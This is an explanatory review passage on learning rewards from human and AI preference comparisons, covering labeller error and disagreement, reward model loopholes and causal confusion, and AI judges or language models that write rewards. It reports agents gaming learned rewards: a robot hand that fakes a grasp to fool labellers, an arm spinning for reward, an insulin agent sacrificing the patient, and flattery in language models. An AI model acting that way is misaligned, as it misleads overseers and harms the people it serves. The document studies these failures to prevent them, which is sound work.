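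A person's mistakes also wouldn't be spread evenly across batches. If someone has a one-in-five chance of getting each answer wrong, about a third of all batches of ten will contain three or more mistakes. Each of those batches exceeds an allowance of 20%, and under the method's rule one such batch is enough to rule out the right reward.

Random mistakes also tend to cancel out, but consistent ones don't. In Pong, labellers consistently cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so a reward for hitting the ball would agree with nearly all of these answers and no batch would rule it out. The 30% rate isn't extreme, since the crowd-sourced answers about the simulated cheetah disagreed with the true reward on 27% of pairs. But many such disagreements may not be random, and some may not be mistakes. In an example from *Preference Transformer*, the program preferred the ant that was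 nearer the goal, while a person preferred the other ant because the nearer one had landed on its back. An experiment that counts the person's answer as an error is judging it by the wrong standard.

### People who want different things

Two labellers can also give opposite answers without either being mistaken. Suppose 60 people want a robot to move fast, 40 want it to move calmly, and all of them are sure. A single reward model learns that the fast clip wins 60% of the time, a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same gap from 100 people who all slightly preferred speed and each chose the fast clip 60% of the time, because the formula treats disagreement between people as if each person were unsure.

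The agent's behaviour is then more one-sided than the answers were. It always moves fast, because it gets more reward that way than by moving calmly 40% of the time, so 40 people get a robot they don't want. If the groups were equal in size, the gap would be zero and the robot's pace would depend on whatever else affected the reward. Combining separate models by vote, as Ji and Chen did, reduces the effect of careless answers, but a minority with different wishes is still outvoted.

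Training a separate robot for each person is difficult because few users will label enough clips, and someone has to check each policy before people use it. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered exoskeletons for medical use, for which US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. As a compromise, they propose a small number of representative rewards, each for a group of people with similar preferences.

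Each user labels a different set of short clips as good or bad. Before using any labels, the program trains a shared network on everyone's clips to predict how the robot's state will change in the next step. This teaches the network useful features of the movement without exposing it to mistaken labels. The program then alternates between assigning each user to the reward that best explains that user's labels and retraining each reward, mainly on the labels of its own group. Labels from other users keep a small weight so that a reward with few users doesn't overfit. Finally, the program trains one policy for each reward.

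This can work with few labels because choosing between existing rewards takes much less information than learning a new one. Suppose one reward gives a user's labels an average probability of 0.7, and another gives them 0.6. If both rewards seemed equally likely to fit the user at first, then after 50 labels the odds in favour of the better match are (0.7 / 0.6)⁵⁰, or more than 2,000 to one. A consistent difference over 50 labels probably reflects what the user wants, although any single unusual label could be a mistake.

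Kim and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with 30 users per robot. Users gave 50 or 100 labels each and differed in how they weighted three qualities, such as stability, steady direction and speed. The researchers measured users' average satisfaction, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal. With three or five groups, the method beat both a single shared reward and a separate reward for each user on all three measures for every robot. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. They introduced five types of error, including short-sighted judgements and plain mistakes, which is more realistic than reversing labels at random.

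However, all the users were programs, each following a fixed rule based on the same three qualities. Real people may differ over qualities that the researchers haven't thought of, or change their minds. Grouping also served some users poorly. For Ant, average satisfaction was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30% of users. More groups might help them, but each would add another policy to check.

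## How can an agent score well on the learned reward and still do the wrong thing?

Even if all labellers want the same thing and never make a mistake, a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to that in the clips people have compared. For other behaviour, its rewards are guesses, some too high and some too low. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, so the agent is likely to end up with behaviour whose predicted reward is too high.

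An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a robot could move in 1,000 equally good ways, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A movement picked at random has an expected error of zero, but the movement with the highest learned reward has an expected error of about 3.2. With only ten movements to choose from, the expected error would be about 1.5. Searching more movements with the same reward model therefore selects a larger error on average. Even if one more movement were truly 2 points better and the model scored it correctly, the agent would almost certainly choose an overrated one.

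Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal its errors on unfamiliar behaviour, because those comparisons show the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. Serious errors are likely when people stop labelling while the agent is still changing, and when the reward model relies on a feature of the clips that wasn't the reason for people's choices. If a video misleads people about what the agent is doing, the reward model can predict their answers perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

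### When labelling stops too early

Christiano and colleagues tested their method without online feedback by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The results were poor, and human mistakes can't explain them because the labels were synthetic. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

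The early clips are probably the cause. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the comparisons show many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad without learning that scoring is good. As the agent improves, it reaches long rallies that weren't in any of the clips. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model must then estimate rewards for situations it has no feedback on, and may estimate them too high.

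Ibarz and colleagues found a similar failure in reward models that had received labels throughout a full training run. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from the best run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents with online feedback in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the published curves, which show one run for each of these three games, the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed.

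An agent can score well and still do the wrong thing partly because the learned reward is imprecisely timed. For example, an agent might repeatedly collect points for approaching a key without ever picking it up.

With online feedback, a loophole like this doesn't last. Once the agent uses it often, it appears in the clips, the labeller prefers other clips, and the reward model learns to give it less reward. If a new agent trains on a frozen reward model, it may find loopholes that the first agent never came across, and no new labels will correct them. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models. Even with online feedback, the actual score sometimes fell for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

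This repair works only if people keep labelling until training ends and loopholes are common enough for them to see. In the experiments with human labels, contractors held a labelling session about every six hours. Between sessions, the agent took about 1.2 million steps, or 22 hours of play. By the end of training, the full schedule provided only about 57 comparisons per session, with two clips each. A loophole that took up 1% of the agent's play would appear in about one of those 114 clips.

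The labeller also has to recognise the loophole in less than two seconds of video. A short clip from an endless Pong rally looks like competent play. The labeller will prefer the other clip only if it shows something better, such as the agent winning a point. If the agent only ever rallies, both clips look the same and the labeller calls a tie.

### When the reward model learns the wrong cause

Suppose a person wants a robot arm to pick up the larger of two boxes, and in every clip the larger box is red. A reward model can fit all the person's choices using either size or colour. If it learns colour, it will reward picking up the wrong box when the larger one is blue and the smaller one is red.

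Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured this effect in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), using two cubes in a simulator and synthetic labels. On new pairs with the usual colours, the reward model identified the better clip 98% of the time. When they swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing. The accuracy of a version that received camera images instead of measurements fell from 83% to 17%, so that version must have relied mainly on colour. More comparisons of the same kind can't solve this problem, because size and colour always occur together in them.

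Much weaker correlations can also mislead a reward model. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. They took an agent that could already do the task and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, producing runs that ranged from expert to very poor. For each task, a program compared every possible pair of 324 runs, making 52,326 comparisons. The reward model learned from these comparisons, and a new agent trained on the learned reward for a million steps.

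The table shows averages over three training runs. The last two columns give the learned reward that each agent earned.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned reward, agent trained on it | Learned reward, agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
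| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the successful agents did. The learning algorithm had therefore optimized the reward well, and the failure came from the reward itself.

In the feeding task, nearly all runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. Let y be the spoon's position along a line through the patient's head, negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. In simplified form, the reward should be −|y|, which is highest at the mouth. The reward model learned something closer to y. The two formulas are identical in front of the face, so they agree on almost all the training data. But behind the mouth, y keeps rising, so the robot could get a higher learned reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head than by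 feeding the patient.

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin very fast. In the training data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly mattered at ordinary speeds. With a weight of 0.1, for example, a speed of 2 adds only 0.2 to the reward, but a speed of 100 adds 10, which can outweigh everything else. When Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds and other irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input, performance improved drastically. The same change didn't help with feeding, where the reward model needed the misleading measurement.

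Leaving a necessary measurement out of the reward model's input also caused failure. In another feeding test, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the input included information about the food, but only 4% of the time when it didn't, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. An agent with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information was necessary for learning the reward but not for feeding the patient.

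Scratching was harder because the tool has to touch the right spot, move between touches and not press too hard. The reward model had all the necessary measurements, but it didn't learn this combination of conditions even with more data or a larger network. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a measurement that showed directly whether the robot had just scratched.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted these failures poorly. When a simulated labeller chose the worse run in just under 3% of pairs, accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance fell steeply. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

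These results come from synthetic labels on a fixed collection of runs. Simpler goals may be easier to learn. For half-cheetah, whose true reward depends mainly on forward speed, the learned reward scored the wrong agent higher with 780 comparisons but was roughly right with 7,140 or more.

### A reward that works for only one agent

A reward model trained alongside one agent can work well for training that agent but fail when used to train another. McKinney and colleagues showed this on the half-cheetah task. They fixed the number of synthetic comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the first agent trained, up to eight million steps. For each length, they learned ten reward models, froze them and trained five new agents on each.

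The longer the first agent trained between rounds of questions, the better it ran, but the worse the new agents did. The researchers think the range of clips explains this. With long training, the first agent soon runs well, so most comparisons show good running. A new agent starts by stumbling, and the reward model has been trained on too few examples of stumbling to help it improve. With less training between rounds, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. The effect didn't appear in a small grid world, so it may depend on the task.

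In the grid world with two rooms, new agents trained on a single reward network performed inconsistently, and some earned almost nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original agent that had trained alongside that reward. Averaging hardly changed how the original agents performed, so their performance didn't reveal that the single networks were unreliable.

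If people need only the first agent, they can keep its policy and discard the reward model. The weakness matters when they want to train another agent on the same reward, for example with a better learning algorithm. McKinney and colleagues argue that a reward that fails in this way hasn't captured the task. The comparisons and the reward have served only to train one policy.

### When the video fools the person

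In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot hand was supposed to grasp objects while a person judged it on video. Instead, the hand moved between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping in the flat image. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

People chose clips that looked like grasping, so the reward model learned to reward that appearance, and training made it more common. This didn't require the robot to intend to deceive anyone. People's answers were wrong, but the reward model had learned to predict them correctly, so it would also have done well on held-out answers. More labels from the same camera would have strengthened the mistake, because people would have kept choosing the false grasp. Language models trained on people's approval can learn flattery in a similar way, which a later section covers.

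*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically for people who see only part of what happens. For any policy, the reward that people think it earns is

apparent reward = true reward + overestimate − underestimate

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which people judge its behaviour too highly or too harshly. If the learning algorithm takes no account of what people can't see, it looks for the highest apparent reward. Suppose it finds a policy whose true reward is below the best possible. That policy can have a higher apparent reward than the best one only if people overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

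The paper calls an increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*, and the false grasp is an example. Reducing underestimation at the expense of the task is *overjustification*. A robot would do this if it got less done because it stopped to hold each object up to the camera to show people it had worked properly. The paper proves that whenever training settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, at least one of these two effects is present.

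### Continued labelling

Continued labelling has worked best so far for behaviour in games, but Tien and colleagues found that it doesn't always work. In a preliminary test, they alternated between training and labelling for 50 rounds. Each round added comparisons of ten new runs by the latest agent with each other and with the original runs. The reward models remained accurate on held-out pairs, but the agents still performed badly.

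A reward model may stop learning from new labels. Cao and colleagues found this when they examined why comparisons had failed to improve a reward learned from demonstrations. As soon as they switched from demonstrations to comparisons, the updates to the network shrank almost to zero and the reward stopped changing, so further answers from people would have had no effect on the agent.

The choice of comparisons also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used comparisons to repair hand-written rewards, which agents also exploit. In a traffic simulation, the reward was based on the average speed of cars, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking a slip road so that other cars couldn't join the motorway. In a simulated garden, tomatoes looked watered to the agent whenever it visited a sprinkler, so it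 never watered them all. The other two rewards were for lockdown rules in a pandemic and insulin for a diabetic patient. The insulin reward prioritised low cost, and the agent sacrificed the patient's health.

Like Cao and colleagues, they keep the existing reward and add a correction, g, learned from comparisons.

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and the labeller compares its runs with those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. If the agent has found a loophole, the labeller therefore always sees its runs next to different behaviour, whereas two random clips of the agent might both show it exploiting the loophole.

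The program fits the correction g with the usual cross-entropy loss and two penalties. One penalty discourages correcting either run when the hand-written reward ranks the pair correctly. The other discourages changes to the better run when the hand-written reward ranks the pair wrongly. The correction therefore mainly lowers the reward of the worse run, where a loophole is likely to be. The penalties fade over time, in case the original reward has other kinds of errors.

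After two rounds of corrections, this method clearly outperformed every alternative in three of the four tasks. In traffic, it did as well as the 2017 approach. Some alternatives eventually caught up, but in three of the tasks their performance tended to fluctuate or decline as labels accumulated. This is a serious drawback in practice, because without the true reward nobody would know when to stop.

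The experiment is among the best evidence for targeted comparisons, although each method was trained only three times. It provides little evidence about human labellers, because all the labels were synthetic and the comparisons covered whole runs. A run in the insulin task had 5,760 steps, which would be very hard for a person to judge.

### Keeping the agent where the reward is reliable

Another remedy is to discourage the agent from behaviour that the reward model wasn't trained on. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the original runs from the agent's new behaviour, then subtracted a penalty from the reward when the behaviour looked new. They tried four penalty strengths, and none helped. Performance got worse because the agent also learned to exploit the second network. This network stayed fixed while the agent trained, so it had the same weakness as a frozen reward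 model.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried limiting how far the agent's behaviour could move from the reference policy while it trained on the unrepaired reward. Repairing the reward worked better, probably because their reference policies weren't good enough to stay close to. Limiting the agent makes more sense when the reference policy is strong, as in Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment, where cautious planning succeeded and aggressive planning failed. But an agent that stays close to known behaviour has less room to improve on it.

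Disagreement among several reward networks can show where their predictions are unreliable, and averaging their outputs helped in the two-room grid world. Neither method helps when the data lead all the networks to the same mistake. For example, if the goal is to choose large cubes, networks trained only on large red cubes and small blue ones may all reward red instead, and their agreement would be misleading.

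To prevent this kind of mistake, the data must include comparisons that separate the features, or the labeller must say which feature matters. Hwang and colleagues gave their reward model the reason "the cube is larger" with each choice. A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, which defines a direction. The method splits the numerical description of each clip into a part along that direction and a remainder, then trains the reward model to predict the choice from the first part alone. In one test, a single model learned two tasks, with the larger cube red in one and blue in the other. After the researchers swapped the colours, the model picked correctly 60% of the time when trained on choices alone and 82% when trained with reasons as well. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, it picked correctly 78% of the time.

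Nayak and colleagues had found that a simple penalty on the reward worked about as well as reasons for each choice, but when size and colour always match, no such penalty can show which one matters. Hwang's evidence comes only from simulations in which a program always gave the right reason. A person might give a vague reason, or not know what influenced their choice.

### Better views and new agents

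None of these remedies would fix the false grasp. Continued labelling would reinforce it, several reward networks would agree on it, and a labeller would give "it grasped the object" as the reason. The labeller needs more information, such as a second camera, a depth cue or a reading from a touch sensor. There is little published evidence that this helps. OpenAI reports that its white lines worked but gives no success rates, and the lines addressed a failure that somebody had already noticed.

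McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a reward model by freezing it and training new agents on it. This can expose loopholes and gaps that the first agent's good behaviour hides, though it doesn't repair them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran this test on their repaired rewards, and new agents learned from them reliably. When they continued training for longer than they had during the repairs, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. A test that runs no longer than the original training can therefore miss a loophole that takes longer to find.

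Both groups could measure the new agents with the true reward. When no true reward is available, somebody has to watch the agents and decide whether they are doing the task. If that person watches through the same camera as the original labellers, a robot that only appears to grasp objects will pass.

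## Can an AI model do the judging, or write the reward?

Continued labelling can correct many faults in a learned reward, but it takes people's time for as long as the agent trains. Researchers have therefore tried giving part of the work to AI models. In some systems, a model that can process images compares examples of the agent's behaviour in place of a person. In others, a language model writes the reward function as a program and revises it after each training run.

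### Judging from still images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced the labeller with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. A person writes one sentence describing the goal, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole". While the agent trains, the program stores images of the scene and picks random pairs of them. It prompts the model to describe how well each image achieves the goal, then to use that description to choose the better image or report no clear difference. The program discards pairs without a clear difference and fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley–Terry formula. As in *PEBBLE*, it then recalculates the rewards of all stored experience, and the agent continues training.

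Wang and colleagues tried this on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water. They also trained agents on labels computed from each benchmark's hand-written reward. The AI model's labels worked at least as well as those labels on every task except folding a cloth. On one task, sweeping a cube into a hole, they worked better. The researchers suspect this is because the hand-written reward also gives points for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

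Asking for comparisons also worked better than asking for scores, as it had with the robots in 2017. When the program asked the model to score single images from 0 to 1, agents did worse on all seven tasks. In the drawer task, most of the scores were 0, so the reward model probably learned to predict 0 for everything. An older approach uses a network to measure how well an image matches a description of the task, and uses that measurement as the reward. It solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes such match scores as noisy and very sensitive to how the task is worded. Its method trains the policy directly on an AI model's comparisons, without a reward model.

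For its robot-arm tasks, *RL-VLM-F* made the arm invisible in the simulator's images so that the model judging them could focus on the object. The arm then can't block the view of the object, but the model also can't see whether the arm hits something on the way. The model's judgements were most reliable when the two images it compared showed very different amounts of progress, and much less reliable when the amounts were similar.

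A still image can show whether a drawer is open or closed, but not the speed or direction of a movement. A picture of Hopper upside down in the air could come from a forward or backward flip, so this version of the method couldn't teach Hopper which way to flip.

### One reward model for many robots

*RL-VLM-F* trains a new reward model from scratch for each task. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single reward model to judge videos of many robots and tasks. They started with a vision-language model and trained it further on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Given a video and a written instruction, the reward model estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and whether the robot has succeeded.

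For a successful demonstration, the correct progress at frame t of T is simply t/T, so halfway through the video counts as halfway through the task. Failed attempts have no such label, because the robot may make progress and then lose it. The program uses comparisons for these, and it can create them without asking anyone:

- A successful attempt is better than a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video of the requested task is better than a video of a different task.
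- A video played forwards is better than one that runs partly in reverse, which looks like a robot undoing its work.

To test the result, Liang and colleagues collected 976 new trajectories at three universities. For each task, they checked whether the model's final rewards put failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order. Their measure is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

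which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for guessing. *Robometer* scored 0.64 (or 0.66 in one passage of the paper). Without ties, that would mean 82% of pairs in the right order. Its closest competitor, RoboReward, scored 0.50, which would mean 75%. A version of *Robometer* trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Comparisons are therefore useful even when no person makes them. But the test measures agreement with outcome labels, not with people who compared the videos, so it doesn't show how well the model judges one successful attempt against another.

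The researchers also used the model to train a real robot arm. The arm started with a general-purpose policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts at a simple task. After at most 45 minutes of practice with *Robometer*'s rewards, it succeeded in 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, *Robometer* raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so 85% means 17 successes and 55% means 11.

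RoboReward did worse because it often gave the maximum reward for the wrong task, such as picking up a different object. The system also used the reward to decide when an attempt had succeeded, so it ended these attempts early and reinforced the mistake. A person would rarely confuse the two objects. *Robometer* made this error less often because its training included videos paired with the wrong instructions, but such pairs protect against only this kind of mistake.

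### Writing the reward as code

The other approach produces a reward that people can read. *Eureka* (2023) describes a program that gives a language model a description of the task and the source code of the simulator. The language model writes several reward functions. The program trains a separate policy on each one and gives every policy a score, F, for how well it does the task. It then shows the language model the best reward function, with a summary of how each term in it changed during training, and asks for improved versions. After a set number of rounds, it returns the best reward function found. The search is for the reward R that maximises the average value of

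F(policy trained on R)

so the reward is only a means of producing a policy with a high F. For pressing a button, F might be the percentage of successful attempts, while R also gives points for moving the hand towards the button.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, shows one round for this same task. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and the program trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst never did. The language model then received the best function and the training record of its terms, including those for reaching and pressing the button, and wrote a revised version.

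According to the same study, reward functions from *Eureka* and similar programs usually far outperform human-written ones. But the measure favours the programs, because they train dozens of policies and keep the one with the highest score, and researchers then compare the results using that kind of score. The method also requires F, a test of success that somebody must already have written. Writing F is often easier than writing a reward, since a program can detect that a button is pressed without specifying how to reach it. But for an elegant backflip, the two are about equally hard.

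*Eureka* can also take human feedback. In one version of a similar program, Text2Reward, a person watches videos of the agent and comments on them. The person might write that the back legs are dragging, for example, and the language model uses the comment to revise the code.

### High scores and strange movements

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such programs on 21 simulated tasks. Except for one method that used less compute, each wrote eight reward functions per round for five rounds and trained 40 policies. REvolve did best overall, but the others performed similarly. The original REvolve ranks policies by people's comparisons of videos. The version in this test ranked them by the benchmark's score, so the results don't show how much human comparisons would have helped.

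Five of the six programs used the benchmark score during the search, either to choose between reward functions or as feedback for the language model. The sixth, RDA, instead used a vision-language model to judge from frames of each run how much of the task the robot had done. RDA was less consistent on tasks where a robot helps a patient and on tasks for a humanoid. The researchers then changed a few simple features of RDA, for example by keeping the best version of each policy from any point in training. The new program still didn't use the benchmark score during the search, and it outranked every existing program except REvolve. The researchers had used the score to choose which features to change, but the ranking held on tasks they hadn't used to make that choice.

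Two of the researchers then watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether each one had completed its task and whether it moved as they expected. Their completion ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on the patient-care tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid.

Some of the gap came from the benchmarks. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned at least 75% of the standard reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple control programs that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's arm scored well while pressing with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A search that maximises such a score will keep these behaviours because they score well.

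The rest of the gap came from the limits of what a video can show. Nobody can read a force of 3,000 newtons from a picture, and people struggle to judge the forward speed of a robot that moves oddly. The researchers expect AI judges to have the same difficulty. Their AI judge had also been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the important part of the task, and they noticed this only when people looked at the clips.

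### Rewards for a described style

A benchmark score also can't guide the search when a user wants a particular way of moving. A robot dog told to trot may pull itself forward with its front legs, drag the back ones and still get a full score for speed. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) had a video model watch each trained robot and describe how its movement differed from the request. The program stores every reward function with its results and the video model's comments. Three copies of a language model use this record to choose an earlier reward function and revise it, with one proposing a change, one criticising it and one making the final decision. The program can therefore return to a promising version if later changes make it worse.

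On three difficult styles of movement, the full method averaged 51% on an automatic measure of coordination. It scored 11% without the record of earlier attempts, and 2% when the video model's comments were removed too. The trotting policy also worked on a real robot dog, with a steadier rhythm than the manufacturer's controller, though each had only seven or eight trials.

People preferred the robots trained by *ROOT* in 51% to 63% of comparisons with other methods, depending on the behaviour. On two of the three behaviours that people judged, crawling sideways like a crab and creeping like a spider, some other methods scored higher than *ROOT* on the automatic measure, which checks the timing of the feet. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that this timing doesn't capture everything people look for.

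Three other AI models also rated the final videos from 1 to 5. The table compares their ratings with a combined measure of each robot dog's balance, speed, coordination and smoothness. LAPP learns from a language model's comparisons of recorded movement data. In Language to Rewards, a language model sets the numbers in a prepared reward formula.

| Method | Trot, AI rating | Trot, measured | Pace, AI rating | Pace, measured |
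|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ROOT* | 4.67 | 87% | 4.50 | 78% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 10% | 4.39 | 14% |
| LAPP, adapted | 3.94 | 0% | 4.17 | 7% |

The AI judges rated the first two methods almost equally, although only one of the robots trotted well by the measurement. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, and in a pace, the legs on the same side do. The measurement combines several qualities, so a low value could mean that a robot moved at the wrong speed rather than moving the wrong legs together. But even with facts from the simulator and three camera views, the judges gave high marks to robots that failed on at least one important quality. Sadikoglu and colleagues therefore warn that AI ratings alone can't establish that the legs are moving correctly.

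### Letting a model propose and people choose

A language model's knowledge may be more useful for suggesting behaviours than for judging them. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) studies how to make a four-legged robot move in a "happy" or "scared" way. The researchers first trained one policy that can follow many styles, each given by five numbers: a speed, a body tilt and three numbers that select a gait. When a user asks for a happy robot, GPT-4 suggests several sets of numbers, the robot performs them, and the user ranks the results.

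A ranking of four behaviours contains six comparisons. The program turns these into many more by treating any short piece of a preferred run as better than any short piece of a rejected one. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to find the five numbers that best fit the ranking. Since the policy is already trained to follow any such numbers, the robot can change its behaviour at once, without further training. In *ICPL*, by contrast, the language model writes new reward functions after each human choice.

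In a simulation where a program ranked behaviours in place of people, the researchers measured the squared distance between the numbers each method produced and those an expert chose. It averaged 0.82 when GPT-4 chose the numbers alone, 0.46 when the program ranked random behaviours, and 0.22 when it ranked GPT-4's suggestions. Random behaviours are poor choices for ranking because few of them come close to what the person wants.

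In a live test, five people each chose two behaviours to ask for and ranked four candidates. They preferred the combined method's result about 77% of the time. They rated it 5.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for GPT-4 alone. Letting people correct GPT-4 in words raised its rating only to 4.2, perhaps because it is hard to describe what is wrong with a gait.

Clark and colleagues also had GPT-4 rank its own suggestions. In a study with 11 viewers, the resulting behaviours scored 3.9, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4's suggestions without ranking and 5.5 for the combined method. This suggests that the user's ranking helps because it adds information GPT-4 doesn't have about what the user had in mind. The studies were small, however. A newer model that watches the robot might rank better, though it would still have to guess what a particular person means by "happy".

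### Labelling by fixed rules

Some comparisons need neither a person nor an AI model to judge them. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a wheeled robot to cross a crowd using 2,000 pairs of clips that a program labelled by fixed rules. If only one clip contains a collision, the other clip wins, with a label of 0.9. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets closer to its goal wins, with a label of about 0.7, adjusted slightly for how often the robot comes too close to a pedestrian. A *Preference Transformer* then learns the reward from these labels.

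The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 500 simulated tests. The policies learned from recorded runs, using three learning algorithms.

| Learning algorithm | Hand-written reward | Reward from human labels | Reward from automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

The automatic labels did best every time, though with IQL the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The rules have an advantage because the test also measures collisions and reaching the goal. People may have rewarded other qualities, such as politeness, that the test doesn't measure.

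The rules are still a human judgement about what matters, written once instead of expressed in thousands of answers. They can also be wrong in ways that the people who wrote them may not notice. The adjustment for closeness changes a label by at most 0.08, so a clip in which the robot gains one extra centimetre while constantly crowding pedestrians still beats one in which it keeps its distance, with a label of at least 0.62. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as socially compliant, but they tested it with simulated pedestrians and did not ask real ones for their opinion.

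### Are human comparisons still needed?

The case for doing without human judgements is strongest where success is visible and everyone agrees on it, as with an open drawer or a straight rope. On such tasks, the AI model's labels in *RL-VLM-F* matched perfect synthetic labels, and *Robometer* improved a real robot with no new human comparisons. AI labelling can also continue until the end of training, which human schedules rarely allow. An AI judge can look at far more clips than people can, so it is more likely to find a rare loophole. Companies use AI judges of text to train language models for similar reasons, as the next section explains.

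Large numbers of labels help only if the judge recognises the loophole. If it doesn't, more labels will strengthen the mistake, as with the robot hand's false grasp. RoboReward's high marks for moving the wrong object show that a real robot can be trained on an AI judge's errors. Choosing among 40 trained policies by an AI judge's rating has the same weakness, because the winner may be the one the judge overrated most.

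Fast movement is also hard to judge. *Robometer* uses eight frames from a video, however long it is. If these frames were spread evenly over an eight-second run of Hopper, they would be 1.1 seconds apart, and a robot rotating at 10 radians per second would turn almost twice between one frame and the next. The judge couldn't count the flips or assess the landings. More frames would help, but the tests in *Robometer* and *RL-VLM-F* mostly involve a robot arm moving objects, so there is little evidence about acrobatics.

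Style is harder still to judge, because people disagree about it. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' judgements had a correlation of 0.83 on whether a task was complete, but only 0.54 on whether the movement was natural. An AI judge can't match both raters when they differ. Someone has to decide whose taste the robot should follow, and the person chosen can express that taste quickly by ranking a few examples.

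In all these experiments, the researchers used a standard independent of the AI judge to find out whether it worked: a benchmark's test of success, labels on recorded attempts, or the opinions of people watching the result. Human comparisons are most valuable for tasks that have no benchmark, where an AI judge's mistakes are also hardest to discover. A team can check the judge by having people compare 100 pairs of clips from the fully trained agent without seeing the judge's answers, which takes less than seven minutes at four seconds per pair. If people agree with the judge on 80 pairs, the true rate of agreement is probably between about 72% and 88%, and the team can look through the 20 disagreements for mistakes by the judge that the agent has learned to exploit.

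## What changed when the method was applied to language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training it from comparisons fits the same framework as training a robot. The language model is the agent, the text so far is its observation, and the next token is its action. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens.

### From clips to whole answers

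People compare whole answers to the same prompt instead of short clips. The reward model takes the prompt x and an answer y and produces a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula then uses the difference between two of these numbers rather than between two sums of per-step rewards.

The agent receives this reward only after its last token. In a 40-token summary, the first 39 tokens get no reward, so the learning algorithm has to determine which of them affected the final reward. Another network helps by predicting the final reward from unfinished text.

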